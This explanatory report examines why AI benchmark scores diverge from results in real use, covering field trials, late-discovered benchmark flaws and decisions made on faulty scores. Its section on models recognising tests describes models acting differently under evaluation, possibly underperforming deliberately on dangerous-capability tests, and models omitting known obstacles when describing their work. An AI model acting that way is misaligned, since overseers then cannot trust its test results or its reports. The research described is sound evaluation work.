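| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks that AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than it had a year before, but it considers the new estimates unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even if it was only for half of their tasks and they were paid $50 an hour (the first trial had paid $150). Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they were holding back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

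In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the rest, so the total falls from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40%. If the developer submits only one of the five tasks that AI speeds up, along with the five that it doesn't, the trial will record a fall from 60 hours to 52, a saving of 13%.

Some developers also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they had an agent work on one while they did another.

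Other sources suggest larger gains, but they are less direct. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of this change of any group, perhaps because they had in mind the earlier trial, in which developers were wrong even about whether AI was helping.

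Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, based on a report that the company's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The inference assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

The more useful people find a tool, the harder it is to recruit a comparison group for a field trial, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

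### Correct diagnoses that didn't reach the patient

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the best of five courses of action for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each patient might have.

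The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to respond as if they were the patient. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| A relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
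|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer when it works alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People who used a chatbot were worse at naming a relevant condition than the comparison group, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. The chatbot users were also no better than the comparison group at choosing a course of action. They chose correctly in less than 44.2% of cases, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

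The middle row of the table helps show where the problem arose. The loss was partly due to people leaving out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only some of what was needed. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

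The rest of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were right, so they picked from the suggestions only slightly better than if they had chosen at random.

To test whether a benchmark would have predicted this, the researchers picked 236 exam questions about the same conditions from MedQA. The models mostly scored above the human pass mark of about 60%, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it had a success rate below 20%. The scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios and models people would do well with. This lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because 236 questions spread over ten scenarios leave only about 24 for each, and luck alone can move a score on 24 questions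 by eight points or so. But the gap between the models' exam scores and their users' success rates is much too large for luck to explain.

Simulated patients, a much cheaper alternative, didn't work well either. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Its choice of action was also oddly uniform, either right all ten times or wrong all ten times in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Agent benchmarks such as τ-bench also rely on simulated customers. The Oxford result is a good reason to compare those simulations with real customers, though it doesn't show that the simulations fail.

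The participants weren't ill but were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms, and people with a real headache may describe it more carefully. The models date from 2024. Newer ones have more medical knowledge, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether this will help real users, because a lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem.

### A sepsis alarm already in use

Hospitals had a similar problem before chatbots. Epic, a large American supplier of medical record software, sold a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by the time independent researchers published a large test of its accuracy (Wong, Otles and colleagues, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

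A common measure for such models is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 in the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

At the alarm threshold examined, the model would have flagged 6,971 of the stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, and the model flagged 843 of these, or 33%. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and would have had no alarm for the other two thirds of sepsis cases.

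The choice of outcome probably explains some of the difference. Epic defined the onset of sepsis partly by when doctors began to treat it, whereas Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. An alarm is of little practical use after the doctor has ordered antibiotics. Another Michigan team later counted only the predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, an early sign that they suspect an infection. On this measure, the model did about as well as chance (Kamran and colleagues, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, 2024).

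Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. In 2022 the medical news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. With that advice, Epic in effect conceded that accuracy in one hospital is limited evidence of accuracy in another.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Researchers can test dangerous capabilities in the same way. Leading models outscore experts on several question-based biology benchmarks, including one on solving problems in virology experiments, which has raised the worry that they could guide an untrained person through dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with physical laboratory tasks that were harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work.

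Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of their safety filters switched off. Nobody received technical instruction. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

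Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, this is weak evidence either way. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues estimate that a trial with such low completion rates had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

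Partial progress is more informative. The researchers split the work into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got that far. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the tasks are pooled, the estimated success rate for the core sequence is about 1.3 times as high with AI, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35 times.

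Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed for planning purposes that AI would raise completion of the core tasks from 18.8% to 40.4%. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted a rise from 12% to 27%. Both predictions imply that AI roughly doubles the success rate, and the trial's results don't rule that out. The predictions were much further off about how hard the tasks are, with or without AI.

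Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why models with high benchmark scores didn't help participants complete more work. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and named the wrong materials. Some skills, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

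The trial may overstate the danger, because the laboratory was already equipped and the tasks were simplified. It may also understate it, because models have improved since mid-2025 and a determined person could get more practice with them than a four-hour training course provides. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### What a gap can mean

When scores and results in use disagree, the benchmark is not necessarily wrong. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that a failed prediction can have causes other than a faulty test.

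In the Oxford trial, the exam questions apparently measured the models' medical knowledge accurately, but it was wrong to assume that this knowledge would reach the people who asked. The trial could show this because it also tested the models alone on the same scenarios. Without that comparison, nobody could have told whether the participants did badly because of the models or because of how people and models communicated. The laboratory trial couldn't include such a comparison because a chatbot can't do physical lab work by itself.

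The maintainer study applies two standards to the same patches, so differences between users can't explain the gap. But the models were only told to resolve an issue, and some might have followed a project's conventions if asked.

A field result also depends on who used the tool, where and when. The developers in METR's first trial knew their projects extremely well, and AI might have saved more time for people who were new to the code. Within about a year, ten of them went from apparently losing time with AI to apparently saving it, although the confidence intervals overlap and selection makes the comparison uncertain. A company choosing a tool today would probably learn more from a small trial with its own staff and the current model than from an out-of-date benchmark score or field trial.

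### When a model recognises the test

Trials are much less practical for some safety claims. Nobody can responsibly let a model run a company's computers to find out whether it will sabotage them, so developers build simulations in which a model could deceive people or break rules without doing harm. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model has this ability and behaves differently as a result, its score describes only its behaviour under test.

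Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1% of the cases that it takes for a test and in 10% of those that it takes for real. If it recognises 80% of the test cases, testers will see a rate of

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

If the model mistakes one real case in ten for a test, the rate in use will be 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%, more than three times as high. Adding more test cases won't help, because the model will recognise most of those too.

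When asked, models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use. On the scale used for the sepsis model, where 0.5 is guessing, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. The study doesn't measure how often models consider whether they are being tested without being prompted, or whether they then act differently.

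Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, added a sentence of context to harmful requests. Across 35 open models, the average share of requests that models complied with fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. The experiment shows that a model's caution depends on how a request is framed, which is a problem for a safety score. It doesn't show that models are generally safer in tests than in use, because describing the situation as real reduced compliance slightly more than mentioning a grader did. Telling a model about a grader also isn't the same as the model working out that it is being tested.

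Awareness of being tested can also lower a model's score. The model might break rules in a simulation because it has concluded that nothing there is real, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Testers therefore can't correct for this awareness by marking every score down a little.

Developers now report the problem themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's November models, states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). He expects safety tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores on most alignment tests as a sign of decline. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had cautioned that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a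 model is reliable across settings.

Records of real use offer a partial check on test results. The November card also reports that the new models more often left known obstacles out when describing their work. If this is common, a developer can look for it in ordinary sessions and compare the rate with that in tests. Rare behaviour is much harder to check. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 sessions, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

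## Why flaws are found late

Most faults in a benchmark's questions, answer key and grader are there from the start, although contamination builds up after release. For example, the paper that introduced GSM8K already contained the soda problem with its wrong answer. People have often relied on a benchmark's scores for a year or more before anyone published evidence of such faults.

The table compares six benchmarks. The delay is the number of calendar months from release to the first public evidence of serious flaws.

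| Benchmark | Release | First public evidence | Correction or withdrawal | Delay (months) | What prompted the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | August 2023 | June 2024 (3,000 questions rechecked, later extended to 5,700) | 35 | An outsider testing a prompting method noticed faulty questions |
| τ-bench | June 2024 | July 2025 | June 2025 (successor, τ²-bench) | 13 | Researchers tried an agent that does nothing |
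| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 (vetted subset), 2026 (wider revision) | 6 | FutureHouse tested its own agents on the questions |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | May 2026 | June 2026 | 18 | Its maker ran an AI-assisted review |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | February 2026 (OpenAI stopped using it) | 18 | Scores stalled, and a model solved "impossible" items |
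| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 (OpenAI withdrew its recommendation), October 2026 (repaired version) | 5 | An independent researcher rechecked 100 items |

τ-bench's successor was not a response to the audit, since it came out a month earlier. Some of the other dates are debatable because narrower complaints came first. For example, the delay for SWE-bench Verified is ten months rather than 18 if Brand and Denain's 2025 estimate that 5–10% of the benchmark was flawed counts as serious.

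The two benchmarks released in 2025 have the shortest delays. People may now check faster, but a benchmark from 2025 can't yet have a delay of three years, and the table leaves out benchmarks whose flaws nobody has found. Typical delays are therefore probably longer than the six in the table.

### Flawed items among ordinary failures

Suppose that a share *e* of a benchmark's items is flawed in a way that makes them impossible to pass. A system with score *s* fails a share 1 − *s* of all items, and these failures include every flawed one. So

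share of failures due to flawed items = *e* / (1 − *s*)

With 100 items, 10 of them flawed, the numbers are:

| Score | Failures | Flawed items among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 10 | 10% |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 80% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 100% |

Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's tasks are flawed in a way that makes them impossible to pass. When models score 2%, a developer who reads the failures sees mostly real mistakes and has little reason to suspect the benchmark. When models score 80%, half of the failures come from the flawed tasks. Models usually take a while to get that good, and by then the benchmark has often become a standard.

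OpenAI's audit implies that at least 16.4% of the items in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. If a model failed all of these items, they would make up about a quarter of its failures at a score of 33.2%, which GPT-4o got when the benchmark came out, and 86% at 80.9%, the best score in February 2026.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found an extreme form of this pattern in physics benchmarks. Physicists examined questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They reviewed 22 such questions from UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems on which the model scored 83%, and attributed 18 of the failures to a faulty question or reference answer, three to the grader and one to the model. Across three benchmarks drawn from public sources, only four of 152 failures were the model's fault.

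The other two benchmarks in that group show that a very large share of flawed items can be harder to notice than a small one. GPT-5.6-Sol scored only 26.5% on PHYBench, where the grader compared how answers were written. For example, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6) and got no credit because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity. With better grading and the flawed questions removed, the model scored 90%. If flaws make 60% of items impossible to pass, scores level off at 40%, and people may conclude that the benchmark is hard.

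### When systems pass flawed items

The formula assumes that systems fail every flawed item. *Hard or Mislabeled?* uses a more general version, in which *c* is the share of flawed items that systems fail:

share of failures due to flawed items = *ec* / (1 − *s*)

The study applied this to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which other researchers had relabelled by hand. Judged by the new labels, 11.1% of the original ones were wrong. One older classifier, ResNet-50, was marked wrong on about a quarter of the photographs, and 28% of those had wrong labels. This gives *c* ≈ 0.63, meaning that ResNet-50 was marked wrong on about 63% of the mislabelled photographs and matched the wrong label on the rest.

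When the study kept only the photographs that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 3.8% of the set remained, and 61% of these had wrong labels. Here *c* is only about 0.21. For nearly four in five mislabelled photographs, at least one classifier gave the same wrong label as ImageNet. The classifiers learned from ImageNet's training labels, which probably contain similar mistakes.

Scores can therefore rise above the limit that flawed items should impose. On SWE-bench Verified, an Anthropic model scored about ten points above the ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit. If models learn a benchmark's errors, they produce fewer of the failures that would lead someone to suspect a flawed item, even though the flaws remain.

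### Why false passes stay hidden longer

Now suppose that 10 of 100 items accept any answer and the other 90 are sound. A weak model that solves 2% of the sound items scores about 12%, and 85% of its passes come from the faulty items. For a strong model that solves 80% of the sound items, the score is 82% and the faulty items' share of passes falls to 12%. Such faults are therefore easiest to see when models are weak and become harder to see as models improve, the reverse of what happens with false fails.

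False passes don't keep scores below 100% either, so they don't cause a stall that would make people ask questions. Developers also have much less reason to investigate a pass than a failure, and audits often start from the failures. Most of the physics audit started there too, so it could hardly have uncovered wrong answers that the graders accepted.

People who look for weak tests also have trouble agreeing on which ones are weak. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found that engineers and AI agents disagreed most about tests that check too little.

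In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the grader passed an agent that did nothing. Finding this flaw didn't require a strong model, so the makers could have run the same test before release. Weak tests are harder to detect when they accept incomplete work only if it is fairly good, because a trivial agent won't pass them.

### What makes people look again

Six kinds of event have repeatedly led people to recheck a benchmark, or could have done so sooner:

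- **A plateau below 100%.** When scores on SWE-bench Verified stalled, OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the dataset.
- **Success on items thought impossible.** GPT-5.2's success on such items in SWE-bench Verified led OpenAI to look for contamination.
- **Disagreement between similar benchmarks.** OpenAI's agent Codex did far worse on SWE-bench Pro than on other coding tests.
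- **Outsiders rechecking items.** FutureHouse did this for Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of the problems in the original SWE-bench.
- **Newer models used as auditors.** Epoch AI's AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath.
- **Results in use that contradict the score.** Epic's sepsis model did much worse in hospital records than in the company's own documents.

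Models' success in practice can also expose a bad benchmark. Ansari and colleagues began their audit because physicists reported that models were very capable, even though the models scored low on physics benchmarks.

A plateau in benchmark scores is easy to misread. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on the benchmark. The model solved 29% of the problems on the first run and 46% at least once across all runs, with each doubling of the number of runs adding less. The researchers then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved. It solved none, which they took as a sign that more attempts would help little.

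A faulty answer key would produce the same result. All the models together had solved 57% of the problems, leaving 43% unsolved. If a third of all the problems had fatal errors that no model could get past, those problems would make up 0.33 / 0.43, or about 77%, of the unsolved ones. In that case, seven or eight of the ten problems were probably broken, and no number of attempts would have helped. This estimate is rough because the later review also covered the hardest tier and people had not yet confirmed all its flags.

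### Little credit for tedious work

Checking a benchmark by hand can take years. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that seven people spent about two years reviewing the labels in RVL-CDIP, a benchmark in which models sort scanned document pages by type. The critics whom Eriksson and colleagues surveyed say that researchers gain more status from building models than from careful work on datasets. It's difficult to measure how many audits this has prevented, but anyone who spends two years correcting labels has less time for work that would probably bring more recognition.

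Uncorrected errors can also spread to later benchmarks, and fixing the original doesn't remove them there. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), errors from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants. The builders of those benchmarks had assumed the old answers were correct.

### Private questions and answers

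Keeping a test private helps prevent contamination, but it also means fewer people can check it for mistakes. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned, and Epoch AI can't share them without written permission. Only twelve problems are public. Outsiders could find errors in those twelve, but only someone with access to the rest could discover that 42% of the whole set needed correction or removal.

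CritPt, a benchmark of advanced physics problems, keeps its official solutions private. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on the benchmark's 70 challenges. Ansari and colleagues had experts work out their own solutions to 56 of them. When graded against these, the model scored 82.6% before anyone repaired a question. The 14 missing challenges can't explain the difference, since the model would still have scored 66% on the full set if it had failed all of them.

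Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, not to flawed questions. But Artificial Analysis doesn't publish its verdict on each challenge, so outsiders can't tell which answers the two graders marked differently.

### Makers who also report scores

OpenAI helped build SWE-bench Verified, published its own models' scores on it, and used those scores to track dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. It also paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath and also publishes results on it.

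A large AI developer has the access and money to audit a benchmark thoroughly, but it also has an interest in the outcome. If its scores have stalled, it has a good reason to look for correct answers that the grader rejected, and much less reason to look for wrong answers that the grader accepted. OpenAI's February audit, for example, began with items that its own model had failed.

There is no direct evidence that either organisation held back an audit to protect its results. OpenAI published the case against a benchmark it had helped create, and Epoch AI announced FrontierMath's errors itself. The conflict of interest may have affected which flaws they looked for, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused the delays.

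### Warnings without a response

People often raised concerns about a benchmark well before anyone corrected it. Gema and colleagues note that others pointed out errors in MMLU in 2023, but nobody studied them systematically until their own audit in June 2024, about ten months later. The independent researcher warned about SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, but OpenAI kept recommending it until July.

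When OpenAI announced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, it warned that models had probably seen the benchmark's items in training. Developers adopted the benchmark as a standard anyway. Readers can't work out from a general caution how many points to subtract from a score, so they can easily acknowledge the caution and then ignore it.

Some warnings included an estimated error rate, but it was often too low. In 2024 FrontierMath's makers estimated that 7% of its problems were erroneous. The creators of ImageNet-Hard, a set of photographs that an earlier model had misclassified, removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* uses a later relabelling, in which 32% of the ImageNet-Hard images taken from ImageNet have no correct label. Early reviewers miss many flaws, and a low estimate then makes another review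 seem less urgent.

### Could anyone have found the flaws sooner?

OpenAI argues that flaws have recently become easier to detect, because models can inspect questions, tests and attempted solutions more thoroughly than was previously affordable or practical at scale. Its own experience supports this, since the developers who screened SWE-bench Verified in 2024 missed many flaws.

Older automatic methods weren't a good substitute for human reviewers. A common one trains a model on the benchmark's labels and flags the labels to which the model assigns a low probability. On RVL-CDIP, this method estimated an error rate of 2% to 6%, while human reviewers found a wrong or uncertain label on 11.8% of the test pages. It caught at most 23% of the wrong labels. Many of the errors were consistent, so the model learned them and assigned the wrong labels a high probability.

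Current models can check an item without first learning from its benchmark's labels. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on any flagged item. But the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion, so the two reviews weren't fully independent.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested models as auditors on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific programming tasks. It scored them against a list of 12 defects that the benchmark's creators had confirmed, including some that made tasks impossible. Different models were good at finding different kinds of defect. But the list came from auditing, so the test can't measure how many defects no auditor found.

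OpenAI's argument is strongest for finding and fixing all the flaws in a large benchmark. Finding out that it has flaws at all takes much less work. If 10% of items are flawed, a random sample of 30 contains at least one flawed item 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). Someone still has to recognise the flaw, and that was the main difficulty with FrontierMath.

Gema and colleagues found flaws in more than half of the MMLU Virology questions they checked. A virologist who read 30 of the Virology questions in 2020 would very probably have noticed the problem.

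## Decisions made on flawed scores, and why their effects are hard to trace

People keep basing decisions on a benchmark's scores until someone finds a flaw in it. At the error rate Gema and colleagues estimated for MMLU, about 900 faulty questions counted towards every score for almost three years before anyone published evidence of serious flaws. These questions may not have led anyone to choose the wrong model. To show that they did, an investigator would have to find a decision that relied on MMLU, work out what the scores should have been, and establish that the correct scores would have led to a better decision.

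### Decisions with a paper trail

Branford and Kraft say that engineers use benchmarks to analyse errors and choose between designs, companies use them to select a model, and operators and regulators use them to judge whether a system is ready for use. This list of typical uses is plausible, but it doesn't include a specific case, such as a training run that a laboratory continued or a model that a company bought because of a particular score.

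OpenAI says that benchmark results inform its decisions about deployment and safety, including those under its Preparedness Framework, and warns that flawed benchmarks can distort research priorities and the case for a model's safety. This is good evidence that the scores matter inside the company, but neither of OpenAI's two audits of coding benchmarks identifies a decision about a model that a faulty score changed.

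According to the audits, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 partly because it was difficult, and withdrew the recommendation after its second audit. Some of the apparent difficulty probably came from items whose grading rejected correct work, so artificially low scores seem to have helped persuade OpenAI to recommend the benchmark.

Anthropic has published a much fuller account of a decision about a model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter protection once a model crosses capability thresholds. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some proxy tests for such work. Some outside testers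 also reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold but couldn't rule it out, so in May 2025 it released the model with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include tighter protection against theft of the model and classifiers that block a narrow range of harmful answers. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less on the same kinds of test, and Anthropic released it under the lower level, ASL-2.

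Even this account doesn't show how much the test results mattered. Anthropic had already decided, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to give its next most advanced model stricter protection, whether or not the model turned out to need it. The company wanted to have the safeguards ready before they became mandatory, and to start improving them early. If the tests had overstated what Opus 4 could do, Anthropic might well have made the same decision.

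### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. The rules took effect in August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply (text in Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). Companies that sign it define measurable risk levels in advance, based mainly on what a model can do. They then evaluate the model, possibly using benchmarks, and release it only if they judge the risks acceptable.

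These duties still let the company choose its tests. Li and colleagues, who audited safety benchmarks, compared the AI Act with American guidance and a Chinese national standard. All three call for documented evidence from evaluations, but none prescribes a specific academic benchmark. The law's existence therefore doesn't show that SWE-bench Pro, or any other flawed benchmark, influenced a particular release.

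One provision of the code uses scores more directly. Companies that sign the code normally have to let independent evaluators test their models, but they can claim an exemption for a model that is similarly safe to one that already complies. The comparison depends partly on benchmark performance, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* article on Kris Yotam's wiki. If a benchmark is saturated, a considerably more capable new model could score about the same as the older one, and the company might then skip the outside evaluation. This may not have happened yet.

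### A purchase that looks right

Broken benchmark items can lead a buyer to choose the wrong model without anyone noticing. Suppose a company wants a coding model and compares two candidates on a benchmark with 731 items, the size of SWE-bench Pro's public set. Model A passes 453 items and model B passes 424, so the company buys A. An audit later finds that 219 items (30%) are broken, the share that OpenAI estimated for SWE-bench Pro.

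| | All 731 items | 219 broken items | 512 sound items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 453 (62%) | 175 (80%) | 278 (54%) |
| Model B | 424 (58%) | 120 (55%) | 304 (59%) |
| A's lead | +29 | +55 | −26 |

B scores about five percentage points higher than A on the sound items. A led overall only because it passed 55 more of the broken items, perhaps because it had memorized the original repairs or because weak tests accepted its incomplete ones. Removing items reverses the order of two models whenever the leader's lead in items passed is larger on the removed items than on the whole benchmark.

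A buyer can't detect the reversal from the totals, even knowing that exactly 219 items are broken. Suppose A had passed 130 of the broken items instead of 175, with its total and B's results unchanged. A would then have solved 323 sound items to B's 304, and its lead would have been real. The published scores would be 62% and 58% in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the buyer needs the item-level results for both models and a list of the broken items.

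Item-level results also help show how much of the new gap could be luck. This depends on the number of sound items that one model passes and the other fails. If there are 150 such items, the gap has a standard error of about 12 items (the square root of 150), so B's lead of 26 is a little over two standard errors. If there are 300, the lead is only one and a half standard errors, and the buyer should treat the models as roughly equal.

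Using the purchased model probably won't expose the mistake. If the scores on sound items carry over exactly to the company's own work, A completes 54% of the company's tasks instead of the expected 62%. Managers may notice the shortfall and attribute it to real projects being messier than tests. They never learn that B would have completed 59%. The company would have to give each model about 1,500 separate tasks in its own trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them.

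### Obstacles to tracing a real decision

The invented company used one score and a simple rule, but most real decisions rest on several kinds of evidence. The effect of one faulty score then depends on how people combine the evidence. Suppose a developer considers a benchmark, a report from outside testers and a forecast, and the benchmark raises a false alarm. The report and the forecast each independently have a 50% chance of raising an alarm.

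- If one alarm is enough for the developer to add safeguards, the false alarm changes the decision only when the other two sources are both quiet, which happens a quarter of the time.
- If it takes two alarms, the false one is decisive when exactly one of the others goes off, or half the time.

An outsider who knows all the evidence but not the rule can't tell which of these applies. Often the people involved probably couldn't either, because they reached a judgment by discussing the evidence, without a fixed rule.

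The record may also omit the version of the benchmark used. In July 2026 the best system scored 80.3% on the original SWE-bench Pro. After the benchmark's makers repaired it in October, even the weaker systems they tested scored at least 87.2% on the new version. A purchasing memo that gives only "SWE-bench Pro: 87%" could describe a record-breaking result on the old version or an unimpressive one on the new version.

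People copy benchmark scores into indexes, papers and forecasts, often without the details needed to correct them later. If an index averages ten benchmarks with equal weight and one score is 20 points too high, the index is two points too high, and readers who see only the average can't tell why. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that many large benchmarks are collections of older ones, which makes it harder to trace where an item came from.

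People can also keep using estimates based on a benchmark after the assumptions behind them prove wrong. For example, Epoch AI estimated that about 20% of FrontierMath's problems were probably too hard for the models of the time, but this assumed far fewer errors in the benchmark than its later review found. Anyone who had used the 20% figure to forecast mathematical progress would have had to notice the review and redo the calculation, and Epoch AI had no list of such people to notify.

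A score's influence is especially hard to undo when developers use it to choose or train models. If a laboratory keeps whichever training run does best on a flawed benchmark and builds its next model from that run, correcting the old scores won't change the model. Branford and Kraft quote an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks". This is direct testimony that a developer chose different models to report results on different benchmarks, but it doesn't show that errors in the benchmarks affected which model the public got.

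Many records that could help trace the effects of flawed scores are private. Under the European code, companies send detailed reports to the EU's AI Office but publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce severe risks. They may also remove sensitive commercial information. Some of this secrecy is justified. Anthropic, for example, withheld details of the biological and chemical threats it had considered because publishing them might encourage or help someone to carry them out. But outsiders then can't check how the company weighed the evidence.

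Even with complete records, someone would have to estimate what would have happened with a correct score. People who approved a release may sincerely believe they would have approved it anyway, but they are judging a situation they never faced, and they have a stake in the answer.

### Withdrawn data that stayed in use

Studies of datasets offer the closest evidence of what happens after people learn that widely shared data are flawed. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) traced three photo and video datasets through 946 papers. Creators had withdrawn two of the datasets in April 2019: MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of faces, and DukeMTMC, a benchmark for tracking people across several cameras on Duke University's campus. Critics had objected that the people shown had not consented and that companies linked to mass surveillance were using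 the data.

Researchers kept using DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M after the datasets were withdrawn. In a sample of about a fifth of the relevant papers, they had used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times in 2020, and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times. Scaled up to all the relevant papers, that is roughly 365 and 270 uses in the first full year after the withdrawals. Some of these projects may have begun before April 2019, but Peng and colleagues also consider their counts too low, because they could not systematically find every derivative.

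Of the 73 cases of continued use of DukeMTMC, 72 came through derived datasets. Sixty-three of them used a single set of cropped images made for recognising the same person in different pictures. Taking down the original website did not affect these copies. For MS-Celeb-1M, the researchers also found 20 public code repositories that still offered models trained on the data, so people could use its contents without downloading a photograph.

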